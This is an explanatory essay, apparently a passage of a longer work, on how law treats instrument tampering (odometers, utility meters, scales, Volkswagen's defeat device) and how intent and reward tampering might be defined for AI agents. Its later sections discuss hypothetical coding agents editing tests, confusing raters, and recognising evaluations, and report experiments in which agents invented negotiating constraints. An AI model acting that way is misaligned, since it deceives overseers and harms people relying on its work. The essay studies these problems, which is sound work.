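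## How are odometers, meters and emissions tests protected?

Laws on measuring instruments depend less on motive than laws on witnesses or bribes do. An odometer is supposed to record distance whatever anyone thinks, so nobody can defend a mileage reading as an honest opinion, the way a LIBOR submitter could defend a number. Many of these laws forbid a physical act, such as resetting a dial, or require a device to work in a certain way.

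### Odometers

According to the U.S. Code, Congress found that car buyers "rely heavily" on the odometer reading to judge a vehicle's condition and value, and that they are entitled to do so. Chapter 327 of Title 49 protects them with several rules that require different mental states.

| Section | What it covers | Mental state in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 32703(1) | Advertising, selling, installing or using a device that makes an odometer register the wrong mileage | None |
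| 32703(2) | Disconnecting, resetting or altering an odometer, or having somebody else do it | Intent to change the reading |
| 32703(3) | Driving with an odometer that is disconnected or not working | Knowledge of the fault, and intent to defraud |
| 32704(b) | Removing or altering a notice about an odometer repair | Intent to defraud |
| 32705(a) | Giving a buyer a false mileage statement | None for the false statement, though the duty to warn of a wrong reading depends on knowing about it |
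| 32710 | A private lawsuit over any violation | Intent to defraud |

Section 32703(4) also prohibits conspiracy to violate these rules. Under section 32703(1), the correct mileage is what the odometer would register within its manufacturer's designed tolerance, so an odometer that reads slightly high within that tolerance is acceptable. The U.S. Code excludes trip meters, which drivers are supposed to reset.

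Suppose Omar restores an old pickup that he plans to keep for the rest of his life. He fits a new engine and resets the odometer from 140,000 miles to zero to mark a fresh start. He seems to have violated section 32703(2), because he meant to change the reading and the section doesn't require an intent to deceive. If he had accidentally knocked a cable loose while mending the dashboard, he wouldn't have meant to change the reading. He could also drive to a garage with a broken odometer, as long as he didn't intend to defraud anyone.

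The difference is reasonable because odometers can break on their own and drivers still have to get home, but few people have a good reason to change the total on a working odometer. Omar's plans may also change, and whoever buys the truck from his estate will see only the odometer reading.

The government can seek a civil penalty for any violation, and a 2012 amendment raised the maximum from $2,000 to $10,000, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Only a knowing and wilful violation is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 150 Recodification Odometer Fraud Statutes*, a fine of up to $250,000.

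A buyer who proves intent to defraud can recover three times the actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. If Omar wound the odometer back to 60,000 miles and a buyer overpaid by $3,000, the buyer would get $10,000, because three times the overpayment is only $9,000. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *Federal Remedies for Used Car Fraud Just Got Even More Powerful* describes the intent standard as relaxed. Some courts have inferred intent to defraud from a dealer's reckless indifference to a suspicious reading.

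Courts disagree about whether buyers can sue under the odometer law for fraud that doesn't concern mileage. A buyer named Owens said she would not have paid $25,858 for a car had she known it was a former Hertz rental. In 2005 the Eleventh Circuit let her sue under the law, although her complaint was not about mileage. In another case that year, the Seventh Circuit required fraud about mileage. The Eleventh Circuit's reading is closer to the text of section 32710, but it lets buyers use an odometer law to sue over other lies about cars.

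The law allows honest repair but controls what the odometer shows afterwards. A mechanic may service or replace an odometer if the registered mileage stays the same. If the mileage can't be kept, the mechanic must set the odometer to zero, and the owner must attach a notice to the left door frame stating the old mileage and the date of the work.

The mechanic may not set the odometer to an estimate. Suppose Omar's odometer stopped at 140,000 miles and he drove about 8,000 more before getting it repaired. A buyer could not tell a reading of 148,000 from a real count, even though it would probably be closer to the truth. A reading of zero and a notice on the door show the buyer that the count was interrupted. If the mechanic instead leaves the reading at 140,000, Omar must tell the next owner that the actual mileage is unknown.

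### Who benefits from a slow meter?

An odometer usually stays with one owner for years, so investigators know whom to question. But a utility company may find a bypass wire or magnet on an electricity, gas or water meter in a shared basement long after somebody put it there. To help prosecutors, several American states presume that the person who benefited was responsible.

If a power, gas or water supply has bypassed the meter, or interference has kept the meter from registering it correctly, section 28.03 of the Texas Penal Code presumes that a person who receives the economic benefit of the supply has knowingly tampered with the supplier's property. Florida's section 812.14 sets more conditions. A device that prevents proper metering is evidence against whoever possesses the property only if a deliberate attempt to avoid payment is the only possible reason for it to be there. The accused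 must also have benefited directly from the lower cost, and the customer must have received the benefit for at least one full billing cycle.

Suppose an inspector finds a magnet on the electricity meter for Lena's flat. If her bills halved in March and she has lived there for three years, the inference that she put it there is fairly strong. It would be weaker if Lena could show that she moved in last week, that her landlord pays a fixed share of the bill, that her bills fell because she replaced an old heater, or that only the landlord had a key to the meter cupboard.

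The Constitution bars the state from making Lena prove her innocence in a criminal case. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume an element of a crime unless the defendant disproves it. Texas law therefore requires prosecutors to prove the facts behind the presumption beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors may then infer that Lena tampered with the meter, but they don't have to.

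The presumption lets the company rely on its billing records instead of having to find out who fitted the magnet. This works well when only one person lives in the house. If five people share it, all of them may pay less because of what one did, and the four who never look at the meter have little evidence to show they weren't involved. Florida's conditions about benefit don't fully solve this problem, because all five may have benefited for a full billing cycle.

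### The grocer's scale

The UK's Weights and Measures Act 1985 relies even less on motive. Under section 17, a trader commits an offence by using a "false or unjust" scale for trade, or by having one for that use. Prosecutors do not have to show who made the scale inaccurate or that the trader knew about it. A grocer is therefore liable even if the scale reads high only because its spring has aged.

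An employee, such as a shop assistant, has a defence if they can show that they used the scale only in the course of their employment and neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it was wrong. The owner doesn't get this defence, presumably because the owner chooses the scale and can have it tested. Customers can't easily test it, and each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

The Act treats short quantities differently. Under section 28, a trader commits an offence by delivering less than the customer paid for, and the prosecution again doesn't have to prove intent. But section 34 allows a defence if the trader proves that they took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence". Suppose a supermarket tests its scales every morning, trains its staff and checks a sample of bags, but one assistant still packs 940 grams of cheese as a kilogram. The supermarket can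 use its records of these precautions in its defence, but a claim to be honest would not be enough on its own.

This is strict liability with a defence for careful traders. The focus is on what traders did to prevent errors rather than what they were thinking, which gives them a reason to keep records of their checks. The burden of proof also falls on the trader, who has the records.

Section 17 separately punishes fraud in the use of weighing equipment. The Act needs this offence because a butcher who presses a thumb on an accurate scale cheats the customer without making the scale false.

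### A car that recognised its test

Regulators face another problem with vehicle emissions, because they approve a new model after testing only a few examples in a laboratory. Even accurate readings are useful only if the car behaves on the road roughly as it did in the test.

Section 7522(a)(3) of the US Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7522(a)(3)) contains two bans. The first forbids removing or disabling a car's emission controls. It specifies no mental state for acts before the car reaches its first ordinary buyer, but after that it applies only to people who act knowingly. The second forbids making, selling or installing a part if one of its principal effects is to bypass or defeat emission controls and the person knows or should know that somebody will use it that way. "Should know" is roughly a negligence standard.

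Federal regulations define a *defeat device* by its function. The definition begins with an auxiliary emission control device, which is any element of design that senses something (such as temperature, speed or engine revolutions) and adjusts the emission controls in response. It is a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless one of these exceptions applies:

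- the official test substantially includes those conditions;
- the device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident;
- it does no more than starting the engine requires; or
- it is for emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, that must not lose power when the emission controls malfunction.

Volkswagen's diesel software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. The official test follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, where the front wheels turn but nobody steers. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to a setting that controlled nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, much less effectively.

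The software meets each part of the definition. It sensed several conditions, used them to adjust the emission controls and made the controls less effective in ordinary driving. It didn't do so merely to start the engine or prevent an accident. A regulator could establish this from the code and the emissions without knowing who approved the software or why.

Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California and beyond. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California regulator's laboratory.

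The limit was 0.07 grams per mile. A car driven 12,000 miles in a year would emit 840 grams at the limit and about 29 kilograms at 35 times the limit.

Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a recall. It later admitted in its plea agreement that the recall's software update made the cars better at distinguishing the test from road driving, by using the angle of the steering wheel. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

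The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, including about 590,000 in the United States. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. The obstruction charge was for employees' deletion of thousands of documents. Two employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, went to prison.

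Those criminal charges did require proof of what people knew and intended. The software was forbidden under the functional definition, and the company's lies turned a regulatory violation into fraud.

### Protecting the engine

Volkswagen's software was an easy case because it detected when a car was being tested. The definition also covers a simpler design that reduces emission controls in cold weather, even if the engineers never thought about cheating.

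European Union law has a similar definition and exception for protecting the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered cars that controlled emissions fully only between 15°C and 33°C, and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had installed this "thermal window" in the update meant to fix the earlier fault. The court held that the engine exception applies only if the device is strictly necessary to prevent immediate risks of damage that would endanger people driving the car, and that it can't justify a device that would operate for most of the year in normal driving.

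Without that last condition, a manufacturer could use the exception to turn off emission controls most of the time, because almost any control puts some strain on an engine.

In England, Mr Justice Waksman decided in *Crossley v Volkswagen* (2020) that Volkswagen's original software was a defeat device, and he called such software "a fundamental subversion of the test". Volkswagen settled with about 91,000 owners in 2022 for £193 million, without admitting liability. In October 2025 the High Court began a much larger trial about diesel cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, with closing arguments in March 2026. The trial concerned sample vehicles, but its outcome affects roughly 1.6 million claims. The manufacturers deny using unlawful defeat devices, and much of the dispute concerns thermal windows.

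### The Paris temperature sensor

On the evening of April 6, 2026, the temperature at the Charles de Gaulle airport weather station jumped by about 4°C. It jumped again on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature that day reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

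The prediction market Polymarket was using this station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Users bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days, and each contract had more than twice the usual volume. One user won $14,000 after the first spike, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. On April 15 another account made $21,398 in profit on a $119 stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Reports differ on whether this trader bet on a high of 22°C or only against a high of 18°C.

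Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system. It cited physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and assigned it to France's cybercrime police. *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July statement by the French gambling regulator ANJ, still referred only to sensors that "may have been hacked".

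The unusual readings, the winning bets and the complaint are therefore well established, but the cause of the spikes is not. The idea that somebody used a battery-powered hairdryer came from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* is misleadingly titled, because the Météo-France statement it quotes doesn't mention a hairdryer. The article also quotes a member of Infoclimat, a weather association, who attributed abnormal readings to work on the station's shelter.

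Circumstantial evidence weighs against an innocent explanation. According to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, cited by NPR, no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike, and the winning bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical one. The trader later deleted the account. But a suspicious bet doesn't prove that the trader touched the sensor or knew anyone who did.

Polymarket began using data from Le Bourget airport on April 19, which removed one reason to interfere with the Charles de Gaulle station but created the same reason to interfere with the one at Le Bourget. Interference could also affect aviation. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the readings, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for takeoffs and landings.

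### Three ways to get a false picture

If somebody did warm the air beside the Paris sensor, the thermometer may have measured that air correctly. That would be different from winding back an odometer and from what Volkswagen did.

| | Altering the instrument | Altering its surroundings | Behaving differently when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Winding back an odometer | Heating the air around a thermometer | Cleaning exhaust fully only in the laboratory |
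| Is the reading accurate? | No | Yes, for the air next to the sensor | Yes, for the car during the test |
| What people wrongly conclude | The car has travelled fewer miles | The whole area was warm | The car is clean on the road |
| What can expose it | Old service records | Nearby weather stations | Measurements on the road |

A law that forbade only altering an instrument would miss the conduct in the second and third columns. A butcher who presses a thumb on the scale falls in the second column, so the law also needs an offence of fraud in using a scale. Emissions law covers the third column by comparing how a vehicle runs in the test with how it runs in normal driving.

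But a rule against altering an instrument's surroundings is harder to write without an intent requirement. An airport worker may park a warm truck near the thermometer or open its shelter for maintenance, and produce the same spike as a gambler with a heater. Banning everything that might affect the reading would make the airport hard to run. A fence around the station and a maintenance record would help, but to tell the gambler from the worker, an investigator also needs to know why each was there.

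Behaving better than usual during a test isn't always cheating either. Whether it spoils the test depends on what people use the result to predict. A learner driver who takes unusual care with an examiner in the car has not tampered with anything, because examiners expect this and the learner has at least shown an ability to drive safely. An emissions test is supposed to show how much a car will pollute in normal use, so the result is misleading if the car's software reduces pollution only during the test.

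### The cost of strict rules

The main disadvantage of rules that ignore motive is that they also cover harmless acts like Omar's reset. Emissions law creates the same problem for a mechanic who has to remove a catalytic converter to reach a broken part, or a driver who fits a different exhaust system that pollutes no more than the old one.

The Clean Air Act's repair exception lets a mechanic remove an emission control to repair or replace it, or as a necessary and temporary step in repairing something else. In either case, the control or its replacement must work properly afterwards, so an acceptable purpose alone doesn't make the removal lawful.

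Under a 2020 enforcement policy, the EPA generally takes no action against somebody over a modification if they have a documented, reasonable basis for believing that it won't increase emissions. Test results can provide that basis. The policy helps a company that sells thousands of exhausts more than a hobbyist who builds one, because the company can spread the cost of testing over its sales.

Similarly, the UK's weights and measures law normally forbids people to interfere with the official stamp on a scale, but lets manufacturers and professional repairers destroy the stamp while adjusting or repairing the scale. An inspector or approved verifier can then test the scale and stamp it again.

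These exceptions are better than a general defence of good faith, because others can check whether the conditions have been met. They can look for the notice on the door frame, measure the exhaust or put a known weight on the scale. If Omar could escape liability merely by saying that he meant no harm, so could most people who wind back odometers.

Strict rules can lose support when compliance is expensive. Some truck owners remove emission controls because repairs cost thousands of dollars and a fault can leave a truck without full power. The EPA estimated in 2020 that people had removed or disabled the controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade. Removing the controls usually also requires reprogramming the onboard diagnostic system, which would otherwise detect the missing parts.

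Federal prosecutors had treated that reprogramming as a crime, under a separate section of the Clean Air Act that forbids tampering with a required "monitoring device". In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with these diagnostic systems, saying it wanted to avoid "overcriminalization". It said civil enforcement would continue where appropriate, so the conduct remains illegal.

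There is a reasonable case for using civil penalties against an owner who modified one truck to avoid repair costs. The case is much weaker for a business that sells the software to thousands of drivers, since it may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Congress could reserve criminal penalties for commercial sellers, and regulators could make emissions controls more reliable, without requiring courts to judge the character of drivers who disabled them.

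## Is intent needed, and can an AI system have it?

Omar probably broke the law by resetting the odometer on his own truck, even though he did not want to deceive anyone. Edwards, the customs officer, coaxed a friend to keep his answers simple, and whether that was illegal depends on whether she meant him to lie. A ban on trying to influence witnesses would catch many harmless acts, unlike a ban on resetting odometers.

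Requiring intent keeps courts from unfairly punishing people for accidents. In some offences, intent also defines the wrong. For example, an order to trade is spoofing only if the trader places it intending to cancel it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes a similar point about deception and about conduct meant to drive a rival out of business. Laws against such conduct cannot be enforced against an algorithm if nobody is willing to look for intent in it.

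Fairness is a much weaker reason to require intent for an AI system, since retraining it is not like sending a person to prison. But intent still helps define what counts as wrong. Replacing the correct amounts in a test with wrong ones looks bad whatever the reason, while whether a persuasive summary looks bad depends on why the system wrote it.

### Substitutes for proof of intent

Nobody can observe intent directly, even in people. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, so they had to go by what the defendant had said and done. When that is not enough, the law has several substitutes.

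Suppose the company in the payroll example sells its coding agent to a hospital. The agent puts wrong amounts into the hospital's tests, the tests pass, and the hospital underpays 300 nurses, though nobody at the company wanted this.

One substitute treats foresight as intent. In American tort law, people who act knowing that a result is substantially certain count as having intended it. English judges went further in *DPP v Smith*, which held that a defendant intended whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen as the natural consequence of the act. English law soon dropped this rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. In a murder case, jurors may now infer intent from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. If it had never occurred to the company's engineers that the agent might edit a test, that rule would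 not allow an inference that they intended it.

The law can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, a doctrine called *wilful blindness*. If an engineer suspected the agent of editing tests and turned off the log that would have shown it, a court could treat him as knowing about the edits. *Constructive knowledge* goes further and covers what a person should have known. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts also add together what different employees know. One engineer may have known that the agent could write to the test files, and another that it edited any file that kept it from a passing score. A court could then treat the company as knowing both, even if the two engineers never spoke.

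The company may also have been reckless, if it knew of the risk and sold the agent anyway. Gervais and Nay think recklessness is a promising approach for criminal cases because it is based on a decision people actually made, to deploy the agent. No one needs to have foreseen the particular harm. They add that companies will find it harder to deny knowing of the risk as evidence about how agents behave accumulates.

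Under an objective standard, a court disregards the company's actual state of mind and considers what a reasonable person would have done or understood. Negligence and contract law both work this way. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed.

Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it acted reasonably. The New Hampshire General Court's *Criminal Code* allows strict liability for a "violation", but not for a misdemeanor, a felony or murder.

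### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should use substitutes for intent when it deals with AI. They say that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also propose that the people who design, maintain and use a program be required to act reasonably, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

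Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that, when asked about a person, lists crimes the person never committed. A public figure who sues a human author for defamation must show that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a chatbot, so they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to reduce the risk of such answers, as a court would in a case about a defective product.

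This standard makes liability easier to establish than it is for human authors. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the reason for protecting human speakers doesn't apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who charge someone with making threats must show that the speaker understood that the words would put others in fear, because otherwise people would censor themselves to avoid liability. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit. Its designers might still restrict what it says, though, and a company worried about negligence claims could make its chatbot refuse to give accurate answers about politicians' criminal convictions. Ayres and Balkin respond that a safety duty can be flexible enough to leave room for useful products, but whether it does depends a good deal on the judges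 who apply it.

Their proposal is a convincing answer to who should pay the nurses, but whether the agent tampered is a separate question. The company could be liable without any tampering, for example if the agent made an honest repair with a bug that reasonable checks would have caught. An agent can also tamper without anyone being liable. If it deletes a test during training and an engineer restores it an hour later, nobody has a legal claim, but the engineer still has to decide whether to let the agent keep the reward.

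The presumption about foreseeable consequences does not help the engineer separate tampering from legitimate persuasion. A higher grade is a foreseeable consequence of both a false summary and a clear, honest one, so the agent would count as intending to influence the rater in either case. The presumption works for defamation because the foreseeable result is itself harmful, which a good grade is not.

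### Intent without a mind

Other writers define intent by how a system works or behaves, so their definitions do not require consciousness. Under Ashton's definitions, which are based on criminal law, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, could foresee by its own estimate that its action would cause the result, and aimed at the result. The agent also intends any step necessary to reach that result. For example, if it aims to get a passing result and can get one only by deleting a test, it intends the deletion.

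*Oblique intent* covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from the action or from its success. Ashton's example is someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect insurance. The bomb will probably fail, but if it explodes, the passengers will almost certainly die, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

*Ulterior intent* is a commitment to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Suppose training has left the agent with a fixed rule of deleting failing tests whenever a deadline is less than an hour away. The agent has ulterior intent before any deadline approaches, and an engineer might discover this by examining it, whereas prosecutors have no comparable way to examine a person.

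The weak point is Ashton's test for an aim, which allows one to infer an aim whenever the agent had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. That is reasonable for a person who fires a loaded gun at somebody's head. But the coding agent could always have written a worse summary, so whenever it writes a good one, it would count as aiming at a higher grade. The bomber would likewise count as aiming at the passengers' deaths, so few cases would be left for oblique intent to cover.

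Carroll and colleagues distinguish intent from incentive. Any system that earns reward from human approval may have an incentive to mislead its raters, but it may never act on that incentive. It may also mislead a rater by accident while trying out actions in training. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They acknowledge that researchers do not agree on how to measure this or how much of it is enough to count as intent.

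Gervais and Nay tested AI agents for behaviour that courts already treat as evidence of intent. In one experiment, they asked an agent to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with missing components, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often under the harshest conditions than under mild ones, apparently because it abandoned the broken tools and started again. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Every negotiation ended in agreement, and the agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

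The first experiment shows that the agent persisted, but not what it was trying to achieve. An agent that aims to get the server working and one that aims only to pass the checks would both keep trying after a failure. They would behave differently only if they could pass the checks without a working server. The invented budgets are better evidence, because the agents made false statements that nobody had asked for and that helped them pursue their assigned goals.

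Gervais and Nay want courts to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, but they do not claim that such systems have minds. Courts would consider the system's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is and where the company deployed it. Opacity and the place of deployment are good reasons to hold a company responsible for an agent that nobody can explain, particularly in a hospital, but they don't help much in determining whether the agent was trying to mislead a rater.

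### A test with numbers

A more precise approach is to ask what would change the agent's choice. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

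The example comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They refine a definition from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner. In simplified form, suppose an agent chooses action *a* over action *b*, and U is the reward it expects. It intended *a*'s effect on an outcome O if:

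1. U(*a*) > U(*b*); and
2. U(*b*, with O fixed at the value *a* would give it) ≥ U(*a*).

Sometimes no single outcome meets the second condition, but a set of outcomes together does. If every outcome in that set is needed to meet the condition, the agent intended all of them.

Suppose the coding agent has three programs to repair, and can either patch or rewrite each one. Automated tests and a human rater each score the repair out of ten, and the company deducts two points for the computing time a rewrite takes. The rater can judge a patch properly but cannot follow a rewrite, and out of goodwill gives it a 7. The agent predicts all this correctly and, for each program, chooses the option with the higher total.

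| | Payroll | Invoices | Rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite (tests + grade − cost) | 9 + 7 − 2 = 14 | 9 + 7 − 2 = 14 | 9 + 7 − 2 = 14 |
| Patch (tests + grade) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Patch, if the grade would be 7 anyway | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Patch, if the tests would give 9 anyway | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Patch, if both were fixed | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| What the agent intended by rewriting | Better test results | A higher grade | Both |

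The agent rewrites all three programs and earns 14 points each time. If confusing the rater brought no advantage, it would still rewrite the payroll program, because the rewrite would earn 14 points and the patch 13. Confusing the rater is therefore a side effect in that case, like Alice's car. Under the same condition, the agent would patch the invoice program instead, because the patch would then earn 15. It therefore rewrote the invoice program to get the grade that a confused rater would give.

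In the rota case, holding either outcome fixed would not change the choice, but holding both fixed would. Halpern's paper has a similar case, in which Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death would be reason enough. Under a test that considered one death at a time, he would count as intending neither.

The result depends on what the payroll rewrite is compared with. Suppose the alternative is leaving the program alone, which would earn 2 points from the tests and 1 from the rater. Holding the grade at 7 raises that total only to 9, and holding the test score at 9 raises it only to 10. Holding both raises it to 16, so under this comparison the agent intended both. The patch is the better comparison if the company wants to know why the agent did not do the job in a way the rater could check.

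The test also excludes oblique intent. The agent was almost certain that the payroll rewrite would confuse the rater, so Ashton's definition would count the confusion as obliquely intended. Including oblique intent seems to make the definition of tampering too broad, because some programs need a rewrite that few raters can follow. The company can address the confusion by requiring a better explanation.

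Intending a higher grade is also not wrong in itself. An agent may add a helpful example to its summary only to raise its grade. The invoices rewrite is objectionable because the extra points come from the rater's confusion. The formula cannot establish that confusion is a bad way to earn points, so someone has to decide that first.

### What the test needs

To use the table, somebody has to know what reward the agent expects from each action. Engineers know how they calculate the reward, but they may not know what reward the agent predicts. The agent's model of the world, if it has one, may be spread through millions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret.

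Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, which requires only rerunning the agent under changed circumstances. The company could tell the agent that the rater has already entered a 7, and see whether it still rewrites the invoices program. Ward and colleagues prove that this version gives the same answer as the first if the agent always adapts optimally to changes and departs from its alternative only for a strictly higher reward, conditions that real systems meet only approximately.

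Researchers tried a test for intent on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". The test correctly shows that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make the explosive. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had intended to teach the user. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the new sentence named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong. Or it may have recognised the text all along and become more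 cautious because of the new sentence, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

The rater experiment could go wrong in the same way. Telling the agent that its grade is already in also alerts it that something unusual is happening. If it recognises a check and behaves better during it, as a car with a defeat device does, the company will learn little about its ordinary behaviour. Changing the grading without announcing it would be safer, but then the agent may not know that its grade is already set, and so would have no reason to act differently.

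### Habits from training

The behavioural test works less well for agents that do not plan. In *model-free reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without learning a model of what those actions cause. After training, it follows its policy, the rule it has learned for responding to each situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people.

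Suppose that during training, raters often gave good grades to rewrites they could not follow, and the agent now rewrites everything. The agent would still do this if the company fixed the grade at 7, so under this test it does not intend to get a grade through confusion. But it has this habit only because confusing the raters led to good grades.

Criminal law has a defence called automatism for people who act without awareness, such as sleepwalkers, and one could argue that it fits a model-free agent. Ashton and Franklin think human habits are a better comparison. Many philosophers count habitual actions as intentional even when the person does not deliberate. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent's behaviour may count as intentional only when the agent is considered together with its training environment.

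That suggests applying the test to the training rather than the finished agent. The company could train a second agent with raters who give no credit for work they cannot follow. If the second agent does not develop the habit, the raters' confusion probably explains why the first one did. This is expensive, and a customer or regulator without access to the training could not do it.

The two ways of applying the test can also give different results. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the right-hand end, so by the behavioural test it did not intend to get the coin. Yet without a reward for getting the coin, it would presumably never have learned to run to the right. Another agent, trained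 with coins in many places, went after them wherever they were.

Developers need the behavioural test to predict how the agent will treat a new rater, and the training test to find out whether their reward process is teaching agents to confuse people. For the training test, the habit should count as much as a plan, because it misleads the rater just as badly and the developers can retrain the agent without proving intent.

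## Which legal tests can define reward tampering by AI?

A company can retrain its coding agent without proving what the agent intended, but it must still decide which behaviour to train away. The channel, means, effect and relationship tests can help because the company can apply them largely without establishing intent. But the tests sometimes lead to different conclusions, and courts developed them for people, who can understand a warning and fear punishment.

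### Functions, feedback and inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) classifies tampering by the part of the reward process the agent interferes with. *Reward function tampering* means interfering with the program that computes the reward from information about the agent's work. It includes *feedback tampering*, which means interfering with the human feedback that developers use to train or update that program. *Input tampering* means corrupting the information the program receives.

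The coding agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the script that adds up its points. A false summary is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the company uses the rater's grade. If the company adds the grade directly to the score, the rater is in effect part of the reward function, and the lie corrupts an input. If the company uses the grades to train an automatic grader, the lie is feedback tampering, and it may also distort the scores of later work.

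Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a grid game in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward at each step is:

*d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be 1 and *r* should be −1. The game starts with these values reversed. Both become correct if the agent crosses the user's square. The agent can also switch either value between 1 and −1 by stepping on a particular square. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks.

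| What the agent does | *d* | *r* | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the user's square and delivers the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Switches *d* to 1 and delivers everything | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that simply maximises its reward will switch *d* and deliver everything. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences it by breaking one of the user's assumptions, and here the user assumed that the agent would neither walk around the user nor touch the switches.

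This is close to a channel test, because the assumptions mark out the routes by which the agent may affect its reward. A person has to supply those assumptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering from a standard mathematical description of the game, because that description doesn't show which squares count as the reward function.

Their definition of input tampering is closer to an effect test. In another version of the game, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward program counts them as real. The camera still works correctly, as the Paris thermometer would have if somebody had heated the air beside it. The agent has tampered because the camera's picture no longer matches the real diamonds as closely as the designers intended.

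Everitt and colleagues exclude from reward tampering what they call gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the reward process. For example, a cleaning robot might empty its bin and collect the litter again.

### A break-in and a rigged choice

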